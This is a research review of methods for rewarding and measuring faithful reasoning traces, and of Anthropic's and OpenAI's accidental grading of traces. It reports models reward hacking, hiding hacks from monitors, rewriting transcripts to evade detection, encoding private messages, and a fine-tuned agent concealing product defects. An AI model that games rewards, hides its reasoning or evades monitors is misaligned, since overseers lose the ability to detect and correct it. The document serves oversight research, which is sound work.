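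They also report that step rewards cut the share of solutions stuck in repetitive loops from 48.1% to 26.5%. But the share was 56.8% before either kind of training, so the whole-trace rubric didn't cause the looping. The increase in self-correction phrases is better evidence that the model learned to write what the rubric rewarded.

Using a stronger judge only partly solves this. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that strong judges preferred a model's responses from after training when they used the rubric, but preferred those from before training when they compared overall quality without the rubric. The rubric rewarded completeness more directly than it penalized wordiness, irrelevance and factual errors.

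*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect some of this during training. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same responses. If the training judge is always too generous by the same amount, the gap between their scores stays constant, so a widening gap suggests the model is learning to exploit the training judge. However, both judges score against a rubric, so both could miss a problem the rubric leaves out.

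Other measures look at how the trace relates to the answer. *AutoRubric* (2025), which covers questions about both images and text, uses a measure called "Strict Accuracy" that counts a right answer only if the model's own reasoning supports it. This catches a trace that argues for one answer before the model gives another, but it wouldn't catch a movie-review model that lists real flaws in the plot while basing its verdict on the director's name.

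*Why2Speak* (2026) describes a reward for depending on the trace. The model decides whether to intervene in a situation, and a correct decision earns 1, plus a bonus of 0.3 if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short. This is a form of mechanism-targeted training, because the bonus depends on how the decision responds to a change in the trace. But the bonus also rewards the model for deciding wrongly when its reasoning is cut short, and the model can earn it with a trace that omits an important influence on the decision.

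### When a trace penalty works

A trace that plainly describes careful mathematical work can earn both rewards, but one that plainly describes a hack doesn't. A developer can therefore look for conflict by asking which behavior gets the most reward and how the trace reward would score an honest description of it. A step reward may cause no conflict while a model solves programming problems honestly, but if the model discovers a hack during training, the same reward may start to penalize it for writing down its plan.

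The strength of the training pressure matters too. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured by a quantity called KL divergence. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best possible trade-off gives each behavior a probability proportional to:

starting probability × e^(average reward/β)

A smaller β lets the rewards change the model more. Suppose the programming model starts with 90% honest attempts, 9.9% open hacks and 0.1% unmentioned hacks. The table applies the formula to the rewards from the opening example and gives the resulting share of hacks, in percent:

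| β | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning the hack | Of which unmentioned | Penalty for the hack itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 33 | 30 | 3.9 |
| 0.05 | over 99.9 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 1.5 |

Under weak pressure, penalizing the mention works almost as well as penalizing the hack, because unmentioned hacks are too rare to matter. Under strong pressure, penalizing only the mention produces a model that hacks nearly every time without mentioning it. Real training may stop well before it reaches these values, but the two penalty columns show that more training pressure improves results if the developer penalizes the hack and worsens them if the developer penalizes only the mention.

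To penalize the hack, the developer has to detect it. If the developer detects a share d of all hacks, whether or not the trace mentions them, the average reward for hacking is 0.9 − 0.7d, which is less than the 0.3 for honesty when d is above 86%. With a penalty of 2 instead of 0.7, detecting just over 30% would be enough. If the developer also mistakenly penalized 10% of honest attempts by 2, honesty would earn 0.1 on average, and d would have to exceed 40%.

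The detection rate also has to stay high during training. A checker that finds hacks by reading about them in the trace might catch 95% at first, but it would catch fewer as the model stopped mentioning them. When the answers are programs, the developer can instead run extra tests that the model hasn't seen and that don't affect its reward. If mentions of hacking disappear but the same share of programs still pass the original tests and fail the extra ones, the penalty has changed the traces but not the behavior.

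## Accidental grading of reasoning traces at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI try to keep reasoning traces out of the rewards they use in training. In 2026 both companies disclosed that they had sometimes failed, and that the programs and language models calculating the rewards could read the traces. Neither company had meant to reward or penalize particular reasoning, so the weight of the trace in the reward (λ in the earlier formula) was unknown and probably small. It is hard to say how small λ would have to be to do no harm.

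### Anthropic's errors

In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic reported that a technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning traces in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. An episode, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, including the trace and the final answer or actions. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems.

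Including the reasoning trace in the reward code's input doesn't always change the reward. A program that only compares the final number with the right answer gives the same reward with or without the trace. But in some cases the reward code included preference models, which score a response by how much people would like it. A preference model could give a good answer a lower score because the trace discussed cheating.

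The same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, points to two other incidents. In one, a separate error exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Redwood thinks even this could have affected the model's behavior, because the end of training can be particularly influential. In the other, Opus 4's traces were exposed, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided clearly whether to avoid training on them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which the evaluation group METR reviewed independently, revealed the Opus 4 exposure.

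Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gave new estimates of the share of episodes that had exposed traces and that Anthropic trained on. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). Redwood had suggested that reading the exact reward input for 100 random samples would probably have caught the 8% error. The last column below gives the chance that 100 random episodes would include at least one exposed trace, which is 1 − (1 − share)^100.

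| Model | Exposed episodes trained on (%) | Chance of finding one in 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1 | over 99 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2 | 18 |

The August figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the one from April, perhaps because it leaves out exposed episodes that Anthropic didn't train on. Redwood had also taken the 8% to apply to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but the August estimate for Opus 4.6 is far lower. All of these estimates are lower bounds. Anthropic said it had believed it had removed almost every source of exposure, but then found more.

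Anthropic's view of the damage has also changed. In April it didn't know how much the error had affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it might have made the model better at keeping secrets. One of its tests, SHADE-Arena, gives a model an ordinary task and a secret side task. In attempts with long traces, Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. On a second test of this kind, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setup.

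By August, according to thezvi, Anthropic believed that the exposure had substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's traces, though it saw no evidence that they had become less faithful. The SHADE-Arena result by itself is weak evidence of the damage, because Mythos Preview is much more capable than Opus 4.6 and might have become better at secret tasks even without the exposure. Retraining the model without the exposure would separate the two causes, but would be very expensive for a model this large.

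### OpenAI's reasons for reassurance

OpenAI disclosed a similar problem in May 2026. In parts of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, graders could read the traces. A grader is a language model that scores an attempt, and the score feeds into the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. OpenAI found the problem after building a system to detect training on traces and running it on past training.

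OpenAI concluded that the grading probably hadn't done much harm. It shared a draft of its analysis with Redwood Research, which assessed the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

OpenAI compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the trace. These graders agreed about as often as two graders that couldn't see the trace but had slightly different instructions. Access to the trace therefore had no more visible effect than a small change to the wording of the instructions.

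OpenAI also scored the trained models on monitorability, which is how well a monitor can identify a model's behavior from what it is shown. The score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A steady score during training is weaker evidence than a repeated run, because some other part of training could have improved monitorability while the exposed traces reduced it.

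In further experiments, OpenAI deliberately applied various amounts of reinforcement learning to traces and found no change in the properties it measured. All but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. Redwood Research finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident a trace sounds. But training may change some properties of a trace much faster than others, and OpenAI hadn't tested whether training makes a model stop mentioning bad intentions that it already rarely mentions.

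The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Learning that OpenAI had trained on traces would have made the reviewer more worried about deploying these models, but the evidence removed about 80% of that added worry. The reviewer estimated about a 3% chance that the grading had taught the models to suppress signs of misalignment, such as mentions of seeking power. Both numbers are personal judgments, not calculations from the data.

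### Why an undetectable effect could still matter

Much of the remaining worry is about rare statements. Redwood imagines that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the trajectories that the affected grader scored. The grader marked down those trajectories and treated all the others as it would have without the trace. The share of all trajectories with a changed score would then be:

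1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵

In a million trajectories, the grader would score 15,000 and mark down about 15 of them because of the trace, a rate of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The review gives 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too large.

Suppose each of these penalties cut the score from 1 to 0. The affected grader's average score would fall by only 0.001, which would be very hard to notice. But the penalty would apply whenever that grader saw the model mention the goal. Rewards in the other 98.5% of trajectories presumably wouldn't favor mentioning it, so little might offset the pressure. Over enough training, the model could learn to leave the goal out of its traces without otherwise changing them.

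OpenAI's comparison of graders couldn't rule this out. Redwood thinks that graders with slightly different instructions could plausibly disagree 3% of the time. With that much disagreement already, an extra 1% caused by the trace would be hard to detect, let alone 0.1%. The monitorability score might not show the change either, if the test tasks rarely gave the model a reason to mention the goal.

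Reading traces directly would require a large sample. If a model mentions a goal in 0.1% of traces, the chance of finding no mention in 1,000 random traces is about 37%. A 95% chance of finding at least one mention requires about 3,000 traces. Showing that the rate had fallen by half would require far more, from both before and after the affected training. Automated monitors can read that many traces, and Redwood acknowledges that OpenAI may already have checked enough to rule out Redwood's example. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

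Whether 0.0015% is enough depends on how much training there was, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 0.0015% would be 150 million tokens. Redwood's own estimate is 1.5 billion, because it assumes that the trace changed 1% of the affected grader's scores instead of 0.1%. Redwood thinks even this small fraction of a frontier training run plausibly exceeds the amount of reinforcement learning in almost any published study of how quickly traces become harder to monitor.

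Redwood suggests a better way to measure the pressure. OpenAI could calculate how much each reward changes when the grader sees the trace, average this over several sets of instructions, and divide by the standard deviation of rewards during training. This would measure how much of the variation in reward comes from the trace. If the standard deviation of the trace's effect were one ten-thousandth that of the total reward, Redwood would expect training on 100 million trajectories to change the traces about as much as training on 10,000 trajectories in which the trace determined the whole reward.

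This estimate assumes that pressure adds up in proportion to the number of trajectories. This would be true of a simple form of reinforcement learning with small updates, but Redwood knows of no strong evidence on whether it is true of frontier models. If small pressures get lost in the noise of training, the estimate is too pessimistic. Redwood asks for experiments on properties of this kind. One experiment could teach a model to make a particular admission in 0.1% of its traces, have a grader penalize the admission, and count how many penalties it takes before the admission disappears.

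Even in Redwood's example, the traces could still help catch harmful actions. A model might generally stop mentioning a goal but still write out its plan when it tried to cause harm, particularly if it needed the trace to work out the plan. Developers would mainly lose early warning, because they would see fewer statements suggesting that a model had bad goals. They might then deploy it or train other models on its outputs without knowing about those goals.

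How much the evidence should reassure readers also depends on how much they trust OpenAI. Redwood couldn't evaluate some key claims in the draft it first reviewed, and OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. Redwood finds the analysis very reasonable if the remaining gaps have innocent explanations, but would not find it convincing if it assumed that OpenAI had chosen what to report in order to reassure people. The public evidence makes a large, general loss of monitorability unlikely, but we can learn little from it about statements that were already rare.

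### Checking whether the trace affects the reward

Developers can check whether reasoning traces are exposed to grading before or during training, so they don't have to estimate the damage afterward. Redwood Research proposes taking random trajectories, changing the trace but not the actions or final answer, and recalculating the reward. If the reward changes, it depends on the trace. Swapping the director's name in a movie review tests a model in the same way.

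Suppose a model fixes a bug and the program passes its tests. The developer could insert "I will make this look finished without fixing it" into the reasoning trace and leave the program unchanged. A reward that depends only on the tests will stay at 1, but a preference model whose input includes the trace might lower its score from 8 to 3.

Some graders give different scores to the same text from one run to the next, so the developer would need to score each version several times and look for a difference larger than this random variation. If a grader reacts only to rare statements, changing a few ordinary words in the trace may not affect its score, so it makes sense to insert statements that a grader would be likely to penalize.

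The check can also miss a grader that receives the trace but usually ignores it. A developer could detect this by adding a random string to each trace and searching for it in everything the reward code receives. Finding the string would prove that the trace was exposed, even if it had no measurable effect on the score. Both checks can run on every training task, whereas a sample of 100 episodes would have had less than a 1% chance of catching the earlier Opus 4.6 error.

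Working from outside the company, Redwood guesses that noticing the main error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty training tasks would take one person a couple of weeks to build. Redwood suspects that many teams were building training tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking that every task hid the trace. If so, a shared check would probably help more than reminding each team of the rule.

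### What the companies say they do

In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. The April risk update describes this practice more narrowly. Anthropic says it doesn't train against monitors that read traces or internal activations, except in the technical error and in supervised fine-tuning on transcripts from earlier models, where some of the filters used to select the transcripts could read the traces.

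Filtering is gentler than a penalty, but it can also favor traces that don't mention the hack. Suppose a set of old transcripts contains 20 hacks that the trace mentions and 20 that it doesn't. A filter that reads the traces removes 18 of the first group and only four of the second. The new model will train on 18 hacks instead of 40, which is an improvement, but the share that the trace mentions has fallen from a half to a ninth.

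Anthropic also keeps the monitors that look for misbehavior during reinforcement learning out of the reward. It tested how much this separation matters by having Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of reward hacks that the monitoring reliably caught. With one attempt, the rewrites lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitoring still caught all of the hacks often enough for Anthropic to treat them as severe. When Mythos Preview had up to ten rounds of five rewrites and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train against the monitor. This is reasonable as long as the monitor's verdicts stay out of the reward.

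Monitors can still influence training, because people at Anthropic read their reports and may respond to a problem by fixing a faulty reward or writing new training tasks. To limit the risk of teaching a model to satisfy the monitor, Anthropic keeps its main monitoring separate from the smaller tests it uses to develop a fix, and draws the training data from a third source. After Mythos Preview misbehaved in early internal use, Anthropic added tasks that penalized actions such as giving itself extra access to a system. Anthropic didn't reward the model for finishing these tasks, so the model had nothing to gain from taking those actions more covertly. Penalizing a model for mentioning a hack is riskier because the outcome reward can still favor the hack while the penalty discourages mentioning it in the trace.

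Anthropic now aims to bring trace exposure below 0.1% of episodes, according to the investment platform Webull. That could still leave up to 1,000 exposed traces per million episodes, so meeting the target would not by itself rule out an effect on rare statements.

OpenAI has focused on the system that detected its accidental grading and that should also catch future cases. Before that discovery, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its reasoning traces free of pressure from grading, and said it had heard that staff were working hard on this. Staff may well have been trying, but the later disclosure shows that their effort wasn't enough without an automatic check.

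The two companies also depend on traces to different degrees. Anthropic doesn't base many of its safety claims on being able to monitor them, so Redwood doesn't treat the errors as typical of Anthropic's safety work. In the November study by Wang, Low, Pachocki and colleagues, OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe, and it has relied partly on traces for it. An undetected change in the traces would therefore weaken more of OpenAI's argument than of Anthropic's.

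### Pressure that doesn't require a grader to see the trace

Earlier experiments found that training on outputs can affect reasoning traces, so a company could hide every trace from its graders and still train its models to write less revealing ones. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that training on outputs has affected Anthropic's models more than the accidental exposure of traces has. He guesses that these models write out much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, partly because they don't distinguish strongly between the spaces for thinking and answering. They sometimes reason in the answer itself, where ordinary training rewards them for sounding acceptable, and the habit of sounding acceptable may carry over to the trace.

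This explanation of the difference is a guess, because the two companies' models also differ in many other ways. A better test would be to train two copies of the same model, scoring one copy's answers for acceptability and the other's only for correctness.

Greenblatt also expects pressure on traces to affect mainly what a model is inclined to write, not what it must write to do a task. If that is right, tests of whether traces still help with mathematics could give normal results even after training has removed the statements most useful to a monitor.

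Training on transcripts from earlier models is another source of pressure. Early in Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic used transcripts from previous models, which had learned from earlier ones. Some of the earliest models had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A later model can learn the resulting style from the transcripts without receiving the reward that produced it.

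OpenAI also sometimes trains models on previous models' outputs. Redwood Research worries that this will make problems with traces hard to fix, since a flawed model helps to train its successors. Correcting the reward code stops new pressure on the traces but doesn't remove habits already in the training data. A developer could test whether models inherit these habits by training matched models on transcripts from before and after a known exposure, then comparing how often each model mentions a planted cue that affects its answer.

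Redwood considers it very plausible that these indirect pressures matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI, and warns companies and campaigners against focusing too much on the grading. GPT-6 Astra has greater control over its traces, and OpenAI doesn't attribute this to direct pressure, which is a reason to take the warning seriously. In the November study, Pachocki and colleagues expect models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable, and none of the causes they identify requires a grader to read a trace.

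## Training traces to predict the model's own behavior

A developer can score a reasoning trace by checking whether it helps someone predict what the model does, which doesn't require deciding what good reasoning looks like. Researchers had mostly used this kind of check to evaluate explanations, and Hase and Potts turned it into a training method for reasoning traces.

### A professor's opinion, step by step

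The method is counterfactual simulation training, where a counterfactual is a version of the question with something changed. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the prompt adds the cue "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." Training on it takes five steps:

1. The developer makes a pair of prompts, one with the professor's opinion and one without.
2. The model answers both. Suppose it answers B with the opinion and A without it, and its trace for the first prompt argues for B without mentioning the professor.
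3. Another model, the simulator, reads the first prompt, the trace and the answer, then predicts what the model will answer without the opinion. Nothing in the trace suggests that the professor mattered, so the simulator predicts B. The real answer was A, so the trace fails.
4. The model rewrites the failed trace to admit the influence, for example: "The evidence favors A, but the professor thinks it's B, so I'll answer B." The simulator now predicts A, and the rewritten trace passes.
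5. Training makes the rewritten trace more probable and the failed one less probable.

Leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite, the loss for the last step is:

loss = −R log p(passing trace and answer) − 0.4R log(1 − p(failed trace and answer))

The weight R depends on whether the trace helped or misled the simulator, compared with a simulator that saw only the question and answer.

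The passing example still ends in B, so training teaches the model to keep following the professor and to say so. Hase and Potts also trained on many of the model's own answers to the prompts without cues, to keep those answers stable. They say the trained model may defer to professors as much as before.

A model can't pass by attributing every answer to the professor. If it attributes B to the professor but would have answered B anyway, the simulator wrongly predicts A and the trace fails.

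In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion in its trace but justified "no" by calling the offense minor. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge this unacceptable and that it would therefore answer "yes", but that it would adjust its response to match her view. It then answered "no", as it had before training.

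### What the training improved

Most cues don't change most answers. On a general-knowledge test, the cues that Hase and Potts kept out of training changed gpt-oss-120b's answer 16% of the time, so a monitor that never reported any influence would be right 84% of the time. They therefore scored monitors on cue-based pairs with the G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers flagged × share of uninfluenced answers not flagged)

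The main gain was 35 points on a scale where a monitor that never flags anything scores 0, and gains on four datasets ranged from 31 to 48. For language inference, the share of influenced answers that the monitor flagged rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A monitor given only the answers hardly improved, so the traces must have become more informative.

The G-mean can make a weak result look strong, because flagging half of all traces at random would score 50%. On the general-knowledge test, the larger model, Qwen3-235B, rose from 34% to 72%, but a model that admitted influence at random could get part of that rise. Random admissions can't explain the language-inference result, because they would have produced far more false alarms.

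Rewriting was about five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. It brought the G-mean to 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning against the same score took more than ten. On unfamiliar cues, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning leveled off at about 67%. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average trace from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

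The gains were much smaller when a language model wrote more general variations of the questions, such as replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. Simulator accuracy rose by about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets this was because the answers became easier to predict, not because the traces improved. Training on cues didn't help with these general variations, nor did training on the variations help with cues.

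The training also did not carry over to cues against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. The G-mean for these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, not far above random flagging. The model had apparently learned to report only what pushed it toward an answer, rather than everything that affected it.

The score could also rise because the model learned phrases that one simulator picks up easily. Testing with a different simulator would help reveal this. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three classifiers to judge whether traces acknowledge hints and concluded that the measured rate isn't an objective property of the model.

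Developers also have to choose which changes to test. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with their own explanations, describes changing the factors identified as decisive in the trace. If the plot is one of them, the developer rewrites the plot and checks whether the verdict changes. This would catch a false claim about the plot but could miss an effect of the director's name, because the trace never mentions it.

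### Ignoring a cue or admitting to it

In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) tried to stop the model from following the cue at all. They asked GPT-3.5 a question without a cue and saved its trace. They then added a cue pointing to a random answer and trained the model to produce the saved trace. In the professor example, the model would learn to argue for A regardless of the professor's opinion.

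The loss is computed on words, but those words come from the model's own response to the prompt without the cue. Any effect of the cue on the model's output therefore increases the loss, so this is mechanism-targeted training, much like training a classifier on altered inputs.

Chua and colleagues trained a model on one kind of cue, in which the user suggests an answer. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer with a cue than without one. For suggested answers, the difference fell from 23 percentage points to 3 on new tasks. In a control model trained on its own responses to ordinary prompts, it fell only to 16. Across eight other kinds of cue, the average difference fell from 43 points to 27, and to 38 in the control.

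This is strong evidence that the model relied less on cues, including cues the training never used, but the reduction was uneven. The model's tendency to change its preference between two texts when their order was swapped barely fell, from 51% to 49%.

Training did not make the traces report cues more often. Among 1,040 answers that followed a cue, Chua and colleagues found that 4% of the original model's answers mentioned the user's suggestion, compared with 0% of the trained model's. The traces became less misleading because fewer cues affected the answers, but the cues that still had an effect were as hard to spot as before.

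In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with verbalization fine-tuning, which trains a model to mention cues. They found cases where a cue had changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but the trace didn't say so. They then had Claude 4 Sonnet edit the model's cue-free trace to acknowledge the cue and end in the cued answer, and trained the model on the edited version.

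The model then underwent reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. On 90% of the prompts, the model was rewarded for giving the wrong answer that a cue pointed to. The table gives average percentages for cues absent from the earlier fine-tuning. Unmentioned cue use is the share of all answers that follow the cue with no mention of doing so.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Mention rate before | Mention rate after | Unmentioned cue use before | Unmentioned cue use after |
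|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 11 | 9 | 88 |
| Consistency training | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 99 |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43 | 94 | 6 | 6 |

Consistency training, which teaches a model to ignore the cues, gave the best result until the reward favored following them. All three models then learned to follow the cues at least 99% of the time, and the consistency-trained model almost never mentioned that it was following them. The model with verbalization fine-tuning was wrong just as often, but a monitor could have caught nearly all of its cue use.

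The reward did not discourage the model from admitting the hack, which probably explains how the mention rate could climb from 43% to 94%. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already mentions cues learns the hack more easily by reasoning about it openly. If a developer penalized every admission, the model would again have an incentive to hide the hack.

The mention rate could also rise without better reporting. Since the models followed nearly every cue after reinforcement learning, a model that admitted following a cue whenever it saw one would be right almost every time. Counting false admissions on prompts where the cue doesn't change the answer would test for this. In a comparison by Hase and Potts, counterfactual simulation training raised the G-mean by 27 points and verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5, perhaps partly because counterfactual simulation training penalizes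 false admissions directly.

### Rewarding traces that carry information

The methods so far need someone to choose the cues. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, avoid this by rewarding mutual information, which measures how much knowing the trace tells you about the output once you already know the question. For each of 16 attempts at a question, they calculate:

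score = log p(output | question, own trace) − log(average p(output | question, trace) over all 16 traces)

For example, if the model makes four attempts and one answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.3 and the score is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after every trace, the score is 0, because the particular trace made no difference.

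In one set of mathematics problems, a deliberate flaw in the checker gave full reward for any negative number. A model trained with this reward and a second one for satisfying a monitor wrote sensible working that ended in 1/2 for a problem about snowballs, then answered −50. The monitor, which read only the question and the working, did not detect the mismatch. Working that ends in 1/2 doesn't make −50 more probable, so the information score would give such an attempt little or no credit.

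With the information score added to the other two rewards, this kind of hacking never became common in mathematics. In programming, the model learned to hack and then unlearned it. In a third task, translating mathematical statements into the proof language Lean, hacking decreased but didn't disappear. In mathematics and Lean, misleading traces had appeared even when the model earned no reward for satisfying the monitor.

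Anwar and colleagues also tried to repair models whose traces had become less informative. They trained these models with the information score and a penalty for changing the model's outputs, without rewarding correct answers or satisfying a monitor.

One model, gpt-oss-120b, had learned to keep its reasoning short. Its median trace had shrunk from 886 tokens to 256, and a judge model's rating of how much of the necessary reasoning its traces contained had dropped from 0.89 to 0.74. The repair raised the rating to 0.86 but lengthened the median trace to 598 tokens. With a stronger penalty on changed outputs, the rating reached only 0.81, with a median trace of 341 tokens. Accuracy stayed about the same throughout. The judge's rating wasn't part of the training score, so it is useful independent evidence, although longer traces tend to get higher ratings.

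Another model had learned to cheat on programming tests while writing traces that fooled the monitor. After the repair, the monitor's accuracy returned to about 79%, its level before any of this training, and the model cheated less.

Fine-tuning on invented company documents had led a model acting as a customer-support agent to deny known product defects in 75.7% of its answers and not mention the concealment in its traces. After the repair, it disclosed the defects every time, and the accuracy of a monitor looking for deception rose from 72.8% to 100%. But because no deceptive answers remained, a monitor that labeled every answer honest would also have scored 100%. The result shows that the model stopped deceiving customers, but it doesn't show whether the traces would reveal deception if it started again.

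Results were less clear for a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The share of Qwen3-32B's traces that mentioned this suspicion rose from 11.8% to 28.1% or fell to 7.2%, depending on the strength of the output penalty. Anwar and colleagues could not tell whether training had revealed suspicions the model already had or made it more suspicious.

A trace can get a high information score without being honest. "The plot is dull, so the review is negative" predicts the verdict very well even if the director's name decided it. Anwar and colleagues prove that a trace must carry information about the output to help a monitor, but that this isn't enough. The trace could state the answer in advance. It could also contain a code, since the score is calculated from the model's own probabilities and a message that only the model can read would score well. The researchers found anecdotal signs of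 such codes in a further experiment, and suggest calculating the probabilities with an outside model.

Paraphrasing the traces and recalculating the score would help detect a code, but the developer would still have to swap the director's name to detect a missing cause. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) targets missing causes more directly, using training that routes the information relevant to the answer through the trace. It reports that this makes shortcuts more visible, whereas standard reinforcement learning can raise reward while leaving them largely unmentioned.

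### Scoring text by rebuilding an internal state

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders score text against a model's internal state instead of its answers. The state is an activation, the list of numbers for one token at one layer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of the model, the verbalizer, to describe an activation in words. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. If h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction, the loss is the average squared distance between them:

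loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

As in the other methods, no person judges whether the explanation sounds right, though here the description isn't a reasoning trace and the model under study doesn't change. The researchers report the share of variation that the reconstructions capture, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Training first on summaries of the preceding text gave 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

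The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true, so the two copies could develop a private code. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

A bigger problem is that the descriptions often made false claims about the text the model was reading, and the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. These claims were usually related to the text's subject, such as naming a historical source that the text didn't cite. Deleting true claims damaged reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

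Other tests did suggest that the descriptions capture something the model uses. In one, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number and included a hidden instruction showing that even numbers would earn reward. The model almost always chose an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's internal state. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. This is better evidence than reconstruction because it tests whether editing the description changes the model's behavior.

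The descriptions can also help investigators. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an exercise in which an automated auditor had to discover the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model. The auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% without them, even with other tools for studying the model's internals.

A description may identify an activation without explaining it, as a barcode identifies a book. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system, by Chalnev, whose descriptions could be used to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple classifiers applied directly to the activations were still better at determining what kind of activation each one was.

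The verbalizer might also be guessing the nearby text and describing that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with models fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the right secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, which guessing the text can't explain because the prompts were the same for all three words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen3-8B was also usually better at identifying facts such as an essay writer's native language from descriptions of its activations than from the essay itself.

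Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of a model's activations mentioned being tested more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the same pattern would appear if the activations represented only the prompt's artificial style. A follow-up could vary style and testing separately, using realistic prompts that announce a test and artificial prompts that plainly aren't tests.

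### Training on one test and checking the others

Each of these methods uses a measurement as a proxy for faithfulness. Sun and colleagues studied how training a model on one such measurement affects the others. They sampled several traces for each question, scored them with a single test, and trained the model to favor the best-scoring trace, in some runs by contrasting it with the worst. They then ran the remaining tests on the trained model.

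The experiments used three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. Four tests changed the trace by cutting it short, adding a mistake, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing it. A fifth compared the words of the question that mattered for the trace with those that mattered for the answer. The last, a parametric test, made the model unlearn the knowledge in a step of the trace, then checked whether the answer changed.

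Training on one trace-changing test improved another in 96 of 144 comparisons, or 67%. But a model could become more sensitive to mistakes without needing more of its trace. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the mistake test increased how much an added mistake lowered the probability of its answer, from 0.097 to 0.191, while the effect of cutting the trace short stayed at about 0.12.

Training on the mistake test also worsened the paraphrase result in eight of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues think the two tests may conflict, because the model has to change its answer to score well on the mistake test but keep it to score well on the paraphrase test. This is plausible, but if each case were equally likely to improve or worsen, eight or more would worsen about 19% of the time.

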